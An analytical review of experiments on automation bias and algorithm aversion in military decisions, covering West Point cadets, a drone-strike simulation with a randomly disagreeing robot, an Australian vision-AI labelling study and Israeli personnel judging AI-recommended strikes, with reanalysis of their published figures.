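Cadets switched less than the public with every type of adviser, and they paid more attention to how well tested it was.

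| Share of trials in which participants switched | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| All advice | 6.5% | 11.6% |
| Adviser described as well tested | 8.5% | 11.7% |
| Adviser described as still in testing | 4.6% | 11.4% |
| AI algorithm | 6.5% | 12.1% |
| Human analyst | 6.1% | 11.1% |

The paper presents the cadets' response to the testing description as a sign of well-calibrated trust. The response was sensible, since an adviser's test record is worth knowing, but in this experiment the description was unrelated to accuracy, so the cadets who heeded it gained nothing. The result may show only that cadets read the messages more carefully.

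Cadets also resisted advice from human analysts almost as much as advice from the AI. The gap between cadets and the public is 5.6 points for AI advice and 5 points for human advice, so most of it comes from cadets' general reluctance to change their answers and has little to do with automation.

The switching rates are uncertain because the paper's summary tables list 14% for cadets and 23% for the public, about twice the rates in its text, and the paper does not explain the difference. In both sets of figures, though, cadets switched roughly 60% as often as the public.

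The best evidence on automation bias comes from a model limited to easy trials in which the AI's advice was wrong. It predicts that cadets follow the wrong advice 8.3% of the time (95% confidence interval 4.4% to 12.1%) and the public 18.2% of the time (15.0% to 21.3%). The model adjusts for age, sex, practice score, AI background and attitudes to AI, and accounts for each person answering several times.

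### What the percentages count

The paper's headline figures are different. It reports automation bias of 3.9% for cadets and 9.0% for the public, and algorithm aversion of 44.4% for cadets and 45.1% for the public. Their meaning depends on which trials they are percentages of.

The paper reports 516 trials for cadets and 1,592 for the public. If 236 cadets each completed five easy trials and received AI advice in 44% of them, they completed about 519 easy trials with AI advice. The same calculation for the public gives about 1,580. The reported totals therefore appear to include every easy trial with AI advice, regardless of whether the advice was right or matched the first answer.

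| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Trials reported | 516 | 1,592 |
| Trials with wrong advice, if that was half | 258 | 796 |
| Switches to wrong advice, as reported | 20 | 143 |
| As a share of all trials | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| As a share of trials with wrong advice | 7.8% | 18.0% |
| "Algorithm aversion", as reported | 229 | 718 |
| As a share of trials with right advice | 89% | 90% |
| Trials where right advice contradicted the first answer, estimated from practice scores | 59 | 382 |

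The chance that a cadet follows wrong advice is therefore about twice the 3.9% figure. The table's estimates of 7.8% and 18.0% are close to the model's 8.3% and 18.2%.

The aversion figures have a more serious problem. The paper defines algorithm aversion as rejecting correct advice, and says its analysis used advice that contradicted the participant's first answer. For all 229 cadet cases to be real rejections, cadets must have started with the wrong answer in at least 89% of the easy trials where the AI was right, which is far worse than guessing. In practice they were right 77% of the time, and at that rate only about 59 trials could have involved a rejection.

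The most likely explanation is that the count includes people who were right from the start. A cadet who correctly answered "friendly", saw the AI agree and kept the answer would then count as averse to algorithms. This is an inference, because the paper's supplement does not break down the results by first answer. The total of 516 could also be the number of times the AI gave contradictory advice across all ten trials, but the paper says it used only the easy trials, and the match with the model's error rates supports that.

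Other researchers have warned about this kind of count. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, by Von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025), points out that reliance can't be inferred when the advice matches a person's first answer, because the person may be following their own judgement. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) likewise defines reliance only for cases where the human and the AI disagree. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of the field by Raees and Papangelis (2026), excludes studies that measured only accuracy, agreement or switching. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin acknowledge that their own measure can't separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's first answer.

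If the inference is right, the similar figures of 44% and 45% arise mostly because half the advice was right and few people switched. So they don't show that cadets and the public are equally averse to algorithms, or that aversion is more common than automation bias in either group. They also don't support the paper's suggestion that whatever protects cadets from following bad advice doesn't affect their reluctance to follow good advice.

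Real aversion can be estimated only roughly, because the result depends on how often participants' first answers were right. Subtracting the reported "aversion" cases from the trials with right advice leaves about 29 in which cadets switched to the right answer and 78 in which the public did. If first answers were right as often as in practice, cadets rejected about half of the valid corrections they received and the public about four-fifths, which would make cadets less averse, as the researchers originally predicted. But if first answers in the easy trials were right 65% of the time in both groups, cadets rejected 68% and the public 72%, which is hardly a difference. Sorting the existing data by first answer would settle the matter.

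### Why cadets followed less wrong advice

Cadets were better at the task, and people who are good at a task have more reason to keep their first answer. The public got 52% of the practice pictures right, barely better than guessing, even with unlimited time and a clear view. When advice is no better than chance, a person who is right 77% of the time and switches in a fifth of disagreements loses about five percentage points of accuracy. Someone who is right 52% of the time and switches equally often loses less than half a point. It was therefore reasonable for many members of the public to defer to an algorithm that appeared well tested, because doing so hardly reduced their accuracy.

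The model adjusts for practice scores, but five two-choice questions measure skill poorly. Someone who guesses on every question will get at least four right almost one time in five. The 8.3% and 18.2% therefore probably still reflect some of the difference in skill.

Skill also affects those figures in the other direction. A participant whose first answer is wrong can't switch to the wrong answer, so the public's frequent early mistakes lower its rate. If we again use practice scores and count only trials in which the first answer was right and the advice was wrong, cadets switched about 10% of the time and the public about 35%. The difference in behaviour looks real, whatever its cause.

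Effort may be part of the cause. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found that evidence of automation bias was weaker or absent when experts did tasks from their own work. Several of the studies that did find it used online workers, who had no stake in the task and a reason to finish quickly. Cadets expect to rely on AI systems in their careers, so they may have tried harder than people filling in a survey. However, they earned their bonus for finishing, whether or not their answers were right.

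Knowledge of AI is a less convincing explanation. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin argue that cadets know enough about AI to be past the point where people rely on it too much. But in their model, AI background had no significant relationship with following wrong advice. They tested for a straight-line relationship, so they could have missed one that rises and then falls. Even so, in the formula from the 2022 survey, the likelihood of switching peaks at a score of about 0.42, and the average cadet scored 0.41. That would put cadets among the people most likely to switch, although the two studies calculated the score slightly differently and the raw averages in the 2022 survey peak at a lower score.

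The three years between the surveys are another difficulty, because people's reactions to a message from an "AI algorithm" may well have changed between 2022 and 2025. The researchers argue that the date should not matter, since identifying an aircraft from its wings and tail does not depend on knowing about technology, but this is true only of the pictures. AI's changing reputation can't explain why cadets also resisted human analysts, however. Nationality might explain it, since the comparison group came from nine countries and the model does not adjust for that.

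Nobody randomly assigned cadets to receive training or tested them before they arrived at West Point. The academy also selects its students, so the results can't separate what it taught them from what they were like already. Defense One nevertheless headlined its report on the study *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026). Horowitz was more careful, telling the outlet that the results suggest training to reduce automation bias could work, and that the cadets' training is probably not representative of the average military today.

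Participants could not revise their answers when they received no advice, so the task also could not show whether people miss a threat because a system gives no warning (an omission error). No adviser returned "unknown" either, the label that the USS Gettysburg's displays gave to friendly jets in 2024.

Serving operators may behave differently from cadets. An air-defence crew works with the same system for months and sees some of its failures, whereas the cadets read one sentence about how each adviser had been tested. Mistakes also have far greater consequences in service than in a classroom survey, which may change how people treat advice. An abstract quoted in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026) reports that Israeli military personnel showed algorithm aversion, especially when a strike risked heavy collateral damage.

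## Two shooting simulations with opposite results

In two experiments, people had to decide whether to fire on a possible enemy, with advice that the researchers presented as coming from an AI. In the American experiment, students and members of the public usually changed their answer when a robot disagreed with them, even though it answered at random. In the Australian one, officer trainees were about equally accurate whether the labels on their screen were right, wrong or missing.

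The opposite results help narrow down when people rely too much on advice. But the experiments differed in almost every way, including what participants could see when they decided, so some of the likely causes are impossible to separate.

### A robot that disagreed at random

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, ran two versions of a simulated drone mission. Each participant made 12 decisions, which went like this:

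1. Eight grey aerial pictures of buildings flashed past, for 650 milliseconds each. Every picture carried either a tick, meaning enemies, or a tilde, meaning civilian allies.
2. One of the eight pictures came back without its symbol. The participant said from memory whether it had shown enemies or allies, and rated their confidence from 0 to 100.
3. The robot agreed or disagreed.
4. The participant answered and rated their confidence again.
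5. The robot responded to the second answer, and the participant chose whether to fire a missile.

The robot disagreed with participants in half the trials, whether or not they were right. It told them it was programmed to process images, but it could not. It also told them that it could make mistakes and that the decisions were theirs. Participants did not learn during the task whether any answer was correct. To make the stakes feel real, the researchers showed them pictures of children and of the damage from a drone strike. They also explained that sparing an enemy would lead to civilian deaths, so holding fire every time was not a safe choice.

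Holbrook and colleagues did not intend this task as a model of real targeting, and remembering ticks and tildes takes no military skill. But it resembles some military decisions in that the deciding evidence is no longer available and the adviser claims to have seen it.

The first experiment had 135 participants, mostly female university students. The robot was a life-sized machine in the room for 66 of them and a projection for the other 69. Their first answers were right 72.1% of the time. They reversed 58.3% of their answers when the robot disagreed and 1.2% when it agreed. Accuracy fell to 53.8% in the trials where it disagreed. The robot's physical presence made no detectable difference.

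In the second experiment, 423 American adults took part online. They reversed 67.3% of their answers when the robot disagreed, and their accuracy fell from 65.0% to 41.3%, which is worse than guessing. In about two-thirds of disagreements, their decision about the missile was also the opposite of what their first answer implied.

These reversal rates are much higher than those in the datasets that Berger and colleagues pooled, where people adopted the AI's answer in at most about a third of disagreements.

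### What the reversals cost

An adviser that picks at random between two options is right half the time overall, but much less often when it disagrees with someone who is good at the task. Participants in the first experiment were right 72% of the time, so the robot was right in about 28% of disagreements.

The published averages also imply how often participants gave up right and wrong answers. Let *x* be the share of right first answers that they reversed after a disagreement, and *y* the share of wrong ones. Then

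0.721*x* + 0.279*y* = 0.583

0.721(1 − *x*) + 0.279*y* = 0.538

The first equation counts all reversals, and the second counts the final answers that were right. Together they give *x* ≈ 53% and *y* ≈ 72%. Holbrook and colleagues do not report these two figures, and deriving them requires assuming that first answers were as accurate in the disagreement trials as in the other trials. At these rates, participants would have changed about 383 right answers to wrong ones and corrected about 200 wrong ones in every 1,000 disagreements.

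When the robot disagreed, participants were more likely to give up a wrong answer than a right one, probably because they had some sense of when they were guessing. Those who kept their answer had rated their confidence at 66 on average, compared with 49 for those who reversed. But right first answers outnumbered wrong ones by about 2.6 to 1. Reversing could therefore have improved overall accuracy only if participants had been more than 2.6 times as likely to give up a wrong answer as a right one, and they were only about 1.35 times as likely.

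The same equations give implausible results for the second experiment. They imply that participants reversed 70% of right answers and 62% of wrong ones, but in the paper's statistical model, participants were less likely to reverse right answers. The published averages may not all cover the same trials, so only the first experiment supports this calculation.

When the robot agreed, participants who kept their answer became about 16 points more confident, although its agreement was random and gave them no information. A crew that gains confidence this way might stop looking for other evidence, though the experiment did not test that.

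More reassuringly, participants were less willing to change their first answer from "ally" to "enemy" than from "enemy" to "ally". Holbrook and colleagues suggest that people may more strongly resist bad advice to harm someone than bad advice to hold back.

### Was it unreasonable to follow the robot?

The advice was no better than chance, as in the aircraft task given to the West Point cadets, but participants had no way of knowing that. In the second experiment, they rated the robot's ability at the task 3.8 out of 5 on average, and their own 2.9. Someone who believes an adviser is better at a task than they are has good reason to side with it when they disagree.

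Holbrook and colleagues argue that participants might have worked out that the robot was faulty, since it admitted it could be wrong and then disagreed with them half the time. But 12 trials are weak evidence of that. If a robot were right 90% of the time and its mistakes were independent of the participant's, it would disagree with someone who is 72% accurate in about four of the 12 trials on average, and in six or more about 16% of the time. Six disagreements should have raised some suspicion but could not have shown that the robot was useless.

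The experiment therefore shows that people will accept an adviser's claim to competence without proof, even when they believe the decision is serious, but not that they will disregard what they can see. Many of these errors might not count as automation bias by the narrower definition that Jovchevski and colleagues use, because the only contrary evidence participants had was an uncertain memory.

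### The Australian pilot

The Australian research began with a 2023 pilot at the Australian Defence Force Academy, which trains officers for all three services. *The Ethics of Vision AI on the Battlefield* (Molloy, Huybers and colleagues, 2023) describes a plan for role players to act out scenes with weapons and protected symbols in front of a camera mounted on a disabled remote weapon. An operator elsewhere would watch the scene on a screen, with labels added by an AI, and decide whether to press a disconnected firing button.

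The software was Athena AI, a commercial product that draws boxes around objects and names them. According to *Gunning for an edge* (McLaughlin, 2023), the team recorded the scenes on the first day, ran the experiment without the AI on the second and with it on the third. This order makes the AI's effect hard to isolate, because the cadets who used the AI either had practised the day before or were a different group, whose skill may have differed.

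The pilot suggested that labels did have some influence on decisions, and the team recommended a more tightly controlled experiment.

### Rifle, camera and label

*The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts* (Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest account of that follow-up. The first round, in August 2024, involved 54 trainees at the academy. Their results showed no effect of the labels, and the researchers suspected the video was too clear for anyone to need help. So they darkened and blurred the clips and ran a second round in September with 27 other trainees.

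Each trainee played a gunner who controlled a remote weapon from 500 metres away and had to protect colleagues on foot. Trainees learned in the briefing that civilians in the area also carried weapons, and that a gunner could open fire only after positively identifying hostile intent. They then watched 12 clips of about 20 seconds each, and could fire at any time by clicking a mouse.

The clips came from two series. In one, a person in military or civilian clothes came out of a cabin holding a rifle or a camera. In the other, a man or a woman walked past holding a gun or a phone. The researchers showed each scene with correct overlaid labels, incorrect ones or none, and wrote the labels themselves to imitate Athena AI. They counted shooting an armed person or sparing an unarmed one as correct.

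| Share of decisions that were correct | Clear clips | Blurred clips |
|---|---|---|
| Correct labels | 78.6% | 69.4% |
| No labels | 78.2% | 66.7% |
| Incorrect labels | 75.9% | 72.2% |

The paper presents these percentages as results for the first series alone, but they match the totals for both series together. In the blurred clips, trainees did best when the labels were wrong, probably by chance.

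The object in the person's hands mattered much more than the labels. Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues fitted a logistic regression, which adds up each feature's contribution to the logarithm of the odds of a correct decision (the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong). For the clear clips in the first series, the model starts at 0.84. A rifle adds 1.72 and a camera subtracts 1.72. Military clothing adds 0.27, and incorrect labels subtract 0.14.

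For a person in military clothing with a rifle and incorrect labels, the total is 2.69, which gives odds of about 15 to 1, or a 94% chance that the trainee makes the correct decision. Replacing the rifle with a camera lowers the total to −0.75 and the chance to 32%. In the blurred clips, the same change lowers the chance from 87% to 20%.

For those clear clips, the model's coefficients are 0.00 for correct labels and 0.14 for no labels, each relative to the average of the three conditions. Both have a standard error of 0.21, which is larger than either estimated effect. The coefficient for the object is nearly ten times its standard error.

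The model thus predicts that about two-thirds of trainees would shoot a harmless person in military clothing who was holding a camera. The Australian Army Research Centre's *Promotion of OP 40*, a short summary by members of the team, explains that the camera had a long lens and that trainees probably mistook it for the rifle they saw in other clips. In 2023 Boshuijzen-van Burken told McLaughlin that researchers needed to find out how soldiers would deal with an AI that labelled a camera as a gun. In the simulation, trainees often made that mistake themselves, and correct labels did not noticeably reduce it.

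### Hesitation or too much shooting?

Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues conclude that trainees hesitated to pull the trigger. They report that in the clear clips trainees were right 96.1% of the time when they should have held fire and 68.9% of the time when they should have shot. If half the clips showed a threat, as the design implies, overall accuracy would be 82.5%, but the paper reports 77.6%. The 96.1% and 68.9% figures also contradict the model, in which trainees judged rifles much more accurately than cameras.

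The numbers fit if 96.1% is the share of decisions to hold fire that were right, and 68.9% is the share of decisions to shoot that were right. On that reading, trainees fired in about two-thirds of the clear clips, shooting nearly all the armed people and about four in ten of the harmless ones. In the blurred clips, they shot about half of the harmless people. This is an inference from the published totals. If it is right, a useful system would need to keep trainees from shooting harmless people, rather than help hesitant trainees recognise threats.

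### What 81 trainees can rule out

A result that is not statistically significant is compatible with no effect, but it may also be compatible with a useful or harmful one. In the clear round, trainees made about 216 decisions under each label condition. They did 2.7 percentage points better with correct labels than with incorrect ones, but a rough 95% confidence interval runs from 5 points worse to 11 points better. For the blurred round, which had half as many trainees, the interval runs from 15 points worse to 9 points better. These intervals treat every decision as independent, although each trainee made 12.

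Modest effects could therefore have gone unnoticed. In the clear clips, accuracy was 2.3 points lower with incorrect labels than with no labels, and the confidence interval includes a loss of up to about 10 points. The West Point cadets followed about 8% of the wrong AI recommendations in the easy trials, and an effect of that size would fall within that interval.

The design also left correct labels little room to improve accuracy. In the second series, trainees were right about 94% of the time when the video was clear. The model also estimates a single label effect whatever the person is holding, so if labels helped trainees recognise cameras but made no difference with rifles, it would average the two. The largest label coefficient is for the blurred clips of the first series, where trainees most needed help. They did worse there without labels (−0.55, standard error 0.31), but the difference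 was not statistically significant.

The trainees reported that the labels influenced them more than their decisions show. They said correct labels had affected them, for better or worse, in 62% of cases in the blurred round and 48% in the clear round. A label may have changed how sure they were of a decision without changing the decision, or their reports may be unreliable.

In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, a shorter article on the same experiments, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues warn that it is too early to conclude that such tools will have no effect in real operations. The data support their narrower claim that researchers should not assume people will always give an AI's output some weight.

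The results also do not show algorithm aversion. Correct and incorrect labels appeared about equally often, so the labels carried little or no information and trainees lost little by ignoring them. The researchers suggest that labels in future experiments should be correct about 80% of the time, which would make ignoring them a mistake.

### Comparing the two experiments

The American study counted how often participants reversed their first answer, but participants in the Australian study gave only one answer. The two studies can still be compared on final accuracy when the advice was right and when it was wrong. In Holbrook and colleagues' first experiment, the robot was right when it agreed with a participant's right answer or disagreed with a wrong one. The derived reversal rates imply that participants ended up right about 91% of the time when the robot was right and about 34% of the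 time when it was wrong.

| | American study, first experiment | Australian study, clear clips |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 135 students | 54 officer trainees |
| Deciding evidence | A symbol they had to remember | An object in the video |
| Form of advice | A spoken reply to their first answer | Labels on the screen |
| Source of the warning about errors | The robot | The researchers |
| Chance to notice wrong advice | Only by trusting their memory | By looking at the object |
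| Accuracy with right advice | 91% (derived) | 78.6% |
| Accuracy with wrong advice | 34% (derived) | 75.9% |

The gap is about 57 points in the American experiment and under 3 in the Australian one. The Australian sample is too small to rule out a modest effect, but it does rule out one close to 57 points, so chance can't explain why the results differ.

### Remembered and visible evidence

The most plausible explanation for the difference is that the trainees could look at the object while they decided. Holbrook and colleagues' participants saw the target picture again, but without the symbol that showed the correct answer. They could not check the robot's answer and had to choose between it and their own memory.

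Difficulty alone can't explain the opposite results. The Australian trainees were right 69.4% of the time in the blurred clips, close to the 72.1% and 65.0% for first answers in the American experiments, yet the labels still had no detectable effect. How certain people felt may matter more than how often they were right. The American participants rated their confidence at about 55 out of 100 before they heard from the robot. The trainees were overwhelmingly confident even when they were wrong, and more so in the blurred round than in the clear one. The two studies measured confidence differently, so this comparison is rough, but it suggests that a poor picture makes people turn to an AI only if they realise how little they can see.

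Having to rely on memory is also not enough to make people defer. The West Point cadets apparently could not look at the aircraft again before deciding whether to switch, but they rarely switched.

### Warnings and visible mistakes

Dobos and colleagues suggest that trainees may have discounted the labels because the briefing warned them about errors. A warning alone is a weak explanation, because participants followed the robot in the American study even though it also described itself as fallible. But the warnings differed. The Australian researchers explained the limits of AI target recognition in a briefing, whereas the robot gave its own warning and then agreed with the participant in a practice trial.

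Many trainees also reported that once they noticed a wrong label from the AI, they stopped trusting the ones that followed. This would have happened early, because a trainee who saw four correct and four incorrect sets of labels in random order had a 79% chance of seeing an incorrect set among the first two. Much of the experiment may therefore have measured how people treat an AI that they have already caught making mistakes. The researchers could test this by comparing each trainee's decisions before and after the first wrong label, although there would be few decisions before it.

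This explanation overlaps with the one about visible evidence, because the trainees could catch a wrong label only if they could see the object. The American participants may have suspected that the robot was wrong, but they never had proof. Neither study can show whether visible evidence helps people judge each case directly or mainly teaches them to distrust the adviser.

### Speech, labels and being challenged

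Holbrook and colleagues' second experiment suggests that speech makes a machine only slightly more persuasive than text. Participants reversed 67.9% of their answers when a humanoid robot disagreed aloud, 68.9% when a talking machine with no human features did, and 65.1% when the machine gave its answers only in a text box. Tossell and Kuenne (2025) also found that robot advisers can influence moral decisions.

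The text box still responded to something the participant had just said. In the American task, people committed to an answer, learned that the adviser disagreed and then had to answer again. The Australian labels were part of the picture and didn't directly challenge a trainee's judgement, so trainees could ignore them without rejecting them. Being asked twice can't explain the reversals by itself, because participants almost never changed their answer after the robot agreed. An explicit challenge might still influence people more than a label does, but neither study compared the two.

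### Civilians and trainees

Military training may have made the Australians more resistant to bad advice, but it is unlikely to account for the whole difference. In the aircraft task, West Point cadets followed wrong AI advice a little less than half as often as members of the public. If training halved both reversal rates in Holbrook and colleagues' first experiment, participants would still be correct about 81% of the time with correct advice and 53% with wrong advice. That 28-point gap is still far larger than any gap consistent with the Australian data.

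Neither study gave civilians and military personnel the same task. The groups also differed in nationality, sex and what the researchers told them about the stakes. Holbrook and colleagues deliberately made participants think about dead children, while the Australian team recommends that future experiments explain the consequences of a wrong decision in more detail. Some trainees found the clips slow and felt no urgency, and the American participants had no time limit on the final picture. Neither experiment therefore shows how people decide when they have only seconds.

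Missing evidence, unseen errors, a direct challenge and a lack of military training were all present in the American study and absent from the Australian one, so researchers can't separate their effects by comparing the two. They could do so by showing trainees and civilians the same clips, removing the picture before the decision for half of each group, and varying whether the advice comes before or after a first answer.

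If missing evidence is the main cause, people at different points in the targeting process will face different risks. A gunner watching live video can look at the object, as the Australian trainees could. A commander who approves a strike from a short brief is more like the American participants, unless someone shows the commander the video behind it.

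## Israeli soldiers judging strikes recommended by AI or by an analyst

*Black Box Warfare* (2026), by Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Yahli Shereshevsky, reports two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. Participants were less willing to approve a strike when the information came from an AI decision-support system than when it came from human intelligence officers. The paper interprets this as algorithm aversion and reports no evidence of automation bias.

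The result is good evidence that participants trusted the AI less than they trusted the officers. It is harder to say whether they trusted the AI too little, because that depends on how often each source was right.

### What the participants did

The researchers replicated the interface and functions of an AI system that a military uses for targeting, and presented strike scenarios on the replica. The University of Haifa's *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. “Traditional” Decision-Making in Targeting Processes*, written before the results, describes the project as an experimental survey. It suggests that personnel might defer to the AI because it seems objective and efficient, or might prefer human analysts because of the AI's limitations and doubts about who would be held responsible for its mistakes.

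The scenarios differed in the source of the recommendation, how much collateral damage the strike would cause, and the amount of supporting information. According to a reader's comment on Schneier's post about the paper, both experiments compared AI with human analysts, and the second added three pieces of source data to each scenario. The researchers recorded whether participants approved the strike and how certain they were.

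According to Shereshevsky's (2026) summary in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, the gap in approval between the two sources was especially clear when the expected collateral damage was high, and it disappeared when participants had more detailed information. His summary and the study's abstract give the direction of these effects but not their size. He also warns that this is a single study with clear limitations.

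According to the same reader's comment, participants tended to approve more strikes if they were more vengeful towards the adversary, male or politically conservative. Participants' certainty was related to their technological literacy. Approving more strikes does not imply trusting AI, since a vengeful officer might approve more strikes from both AI and analysts and still prefer the analysts' recommendations. Vengefulness has no bearing on whether a target is valid, so if it affects approval, the same recommendation could be approved or rejected depending on who is on duty.

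Most participants had probably never approved a real strike. In the Israeli forces, only a commander can make the final decision to use force, as the legal journal JUSTICE explains, and few armies have 2,000 people in that position. The participants still resemble the people who do this work more than students or online volunteers do.

### Trusting the AI less than an analyst

If the AI in the scenarios would have been wrong more often than the officers, approving fewer of its recommendations was sensible and not algorithm aversion. Participants may have had reasons to expect more errors from the AI, such as news reports about such systems or their own experience with them.

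The comparison also can't rule out that participants relied too much on both sources. Suppose 70 of every 100 recommendations from each source are valid, and reviewers approve 90 of the officers' and 80 of the AI's. They would approve at least 20 invalid strikes recommended by the officers and at least 10 recommended by the AI. A researcher who compared only the approval rates would report aversion to the AI and miss that reviewers also relied on it too much.

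Researchers can detect commission errors only by including some wrong recommendations and counting how many people approve them. The abstract and Shereshevsky's summary report approval but not accuracy, and neither mentions wrong recommendations. If every scenario described a valid target, nobody could have made a commission error, and the finding of no automation bias would mean only that participants did not favour the AI over a human analyst.

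The Israeli results count against some writers' argument that people defer to machines because machines seem more objective than colleagues, at least when strikes are presented on a screen and the source of the recommendation is named. They also differ from the West Point results, in which cadets resisted advice from human analysts almost as much as advice from an algorithm. However, the cadets' task involved no estimate of how many civilians would die.

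### Heavier expected harm

Shandler, Gross and Shereshevsky take the larger gap at high collateral damage as evidence that people become more wary of machines as the stakes rise. Two other explanations would also account for this pattern without any change in how people regard the AI.

The same discount on AI recommendations can produce a larger gap in approval rates when participants are already divided about a strike. Suppose that learning a recommendation came from an AI halves the odds of approval in every case. If 95% of participants would approve a low-harm strike on an officer's recommendation, about 90% would approve it on the AI's, a gap of 5 points. If 50% would approve a high-harm strike on an officer's recommendation, 33% would approve it on the AI's, a gap of 17 points.

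The other is that more harm calls for more certainty. Let *V* be the military value of hitting the right target, *C* the expected civilian harm measured on the same scale, and *p* the reviewer's belief that the target is what the recommendation describes. A reviewer who weighs the two would approve the strike if *pV* is greater than *C*, that is, if *p* is greater than *C*/*V*. A reviewer who thinks the officers are right 90% of the time and the AI 80% would approve both recommendations if the harm is 30% of the target's value, but only the officers' if it is 85%. No commander can put lives and military advantage on one scale, but the example shows that a small, constant difference in trust may change the decision only when the harm is heavy. Being stricter with the AI in those cases would be good judgement if it really was slightly less accurate.

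Participants may also have worried about blame. An officer who approves a strike that kills many civilians might find it easier to defend relying on a colleague than on a program. The University of Haifa description mentions accountability as a reason people might prefer human assessments, and accountability would matter more as the expected harm grew. This motive is unrelated to accuracy, so evidence that the AI was right more often would not remove it.

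Holbrook and colleagues' drone simulation showed that high stakes do not always make people resist a machine. But the study had no human adviser for comparison, so participants might have given in to a person even more often.

Every effect described so far concerns advice to attack. In such scenarios, reluctance to strike on a machine's recommendation would look the same as a general distrust of machines, but the two have different consequences. If the system warned that a family had moved into a building on the target list, a commander who distrusts the AI in general might dismiss the warning and go ahead with the strike, killing civilians. Researchers could distinguish the two attitudes by having the AI and the officers sometimes recommend holding fire.

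### More information, more approval?

According to the abstract, "explainable AI" features reduced aversion and led to more thoughtful evaluations. Explainable AI usually means methods that show how or why a system reached its output. *Explainable AI in the military domain* (2024) notes that numerous bodies have argued against using unexplainable AI in weapon systems. But if the feature was three pieces of source data, participants saw some of what went into the recommendation and still had to guess how the system had weighed it.

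The gap could have closed because participants approved more of the AI's recommendations, or because the extra data exposed weak evidence and they approved fewer of the officers'. The abstract's wording suggests the first explanation. Even if that is right, the extra approvals might be good or bad decisions. The invented figures below show why a count of approvals isn't enough to tell which. In each row, 90 of the 100 recommendations are valid and 10 are wrong.

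| Source and information | Valid strikes approved | Wrong strikes approved | Total approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officers, no source data | 72 | 4 | 76 |
| AI, no source data | 63 | 3 | 66 |
| AI with source data, if reviewers only become more willing | 72 | 4 | 76 |
| AI with source data, if reviewers also judge better | 74 | 2 | 76 |

In the last two rows, approval of the AI rises to match approval of the officers. In the third row, reviewers have only lowered their standards for the AI, while in the fourth they approve half as many wrong strikes. A common measure of how well reviewers tell valid strikes from wrong ones is *d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*), where *H* is the share of valid strikes approved, *F* is the share of wrong ones approved, and *z* converts each share into a position on the normal curve. A score of zero means reviewers can't tell the two apart at all. *d′* is about 1.1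 in the third row and about 1.8 in the fourth. Calculating it requires recommendations that are known to be wrong.

More thoughtful evaluation may help, but it does not replace that measurement, because gains on some recommendations can hide losses on others, as they appeared to in Shi and colleagues' data.

Supporting data probably also makes reviewers more confident than it should. A system nominates someone by mistake because some of the data pointed that way, so if it displays the items that counted most, its wrong nominations will have persuasive evidence too. Suppose 95% of its valid nominations and 85% of its wrong ones come with three convincing items. A reviewer who was 90% sure before seeing them should now be 91% sure, though many people would feel much surer than that. If live video looked convincing for 95% of valid nominations but only 20% of wrong ones, the same reviewer should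 move to about 98%. Another commenter on Schneier's post raised a related worry, that a reviewer may see some of the inputs but can't tell whether the system has withheld others.

Whether source data counts as verification depends on who selected it. A reviewer gets some independent check from three raw intercepts that can be searched and compared with others, but three lines selected by the system are part of the recommendation being checked. A useful experiment would show some participants the strongest evidence against the strike as well as the evidence for it.

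It is also unclear how strongly the data support the claim that the gap disappeared. Shereshevsky writes that more information "eliminated" it, while the abstract says only that explanations reduced aversion. If the two experiments were equal in size, half the participants in each saw AI recommendations, everyone made one decision, and approval was near 50%, each gap would have a margin of error of about 6 percentage points, and the change in the gap between experiments would have a margin of about 9. A 10-point gap in the first experiment would then be statistically significant and a 4-point gap in the second would not, but the 6-point difference between them could easily be due to chance. These margins would be narrower if each person made several decisions. If the extra information appeared only in the second experiment, differences between the two groups of participants could also have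 affected the result.

### The case that researchers have overlooked aversion

Shereshevsky argues that legal and ethical scholars often assume, frequently without empirical evidence, that commanders will defer to AI so much that their review is little more than a rubber stamp. In his view, these scholars also ignore broader research on how people use algorithms, including findings that people are often reluctant to rely on machines when much is at risk. He fears that repetition is turning the assumption into conventional wisdom.

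The assumption that people always defer to AI is easy to find. In *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It*, Hehir (2026) states as a general fact that decision-support systems leave people vulnerable to automation bias. But in the civilian datasets that Berger and colleagues pooled, people who disagreed with the AI usually kept their own answer, even when the AI was right. Anyone who designed a review process around that assumption would have been wrong about most of those decisions.

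Shereshevsky's argument is stronger against the claim that automation bias is inevitable than against concern about the bias. Patriot crews fired on aircraft that their system had misclassified, and participants in the study by Holbrook and colleagues abandoned correct answers after random advice from a robot. These cases show that people who are making lethal decisions, or believe they are, sometimes follow bad advice. Shereshevsky does not deny this. He calls for research into the conditions that produce each fault, and the evidence supports that call.

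Neglecting aversion could do harm in practice. A force that believes its officers defer too much may add warnings or extra signatures to AI recommendations. If the officers were already too sceptical, this would make them reject more good advice and turn to other sources, which may be worse. Suppose human analysts are wrong in 20% of their nominations and the AI in 10%. A staff that can't tell good nominations from bad and approves 80 strikes would make about 16 mistakes if it took them all from the analysts and about 8 if it took them all from the AI. Distrusting the AI would therefore double the number of mistakes, though it would halve the number if the error rates were reversed.

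Aversion to AI recommendations would not necessarily keep the number of strikes low. Shereshevsky gives the example of a human-led process that finds 100 lawful targets in a year and an AI system that generates 50 a day, or about 18,000 a year. If reviewers approved 90% of the human nominations and only 10% of the AI's, they would still approve more than 1,800 AI-nominated strikes, compared with 90 nominated by humans. Shereshevsky and Yuval Shany, a law professor, argue that this increase in capacity threatens restraint in war even if every target is lawful, because armed forces have often held back from lawful attacks partly for lack of means. Shereshevsky presents this as a theoretical argument and says it is an open question whether armies without such systems would destroy less.

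### From the scenario to the war

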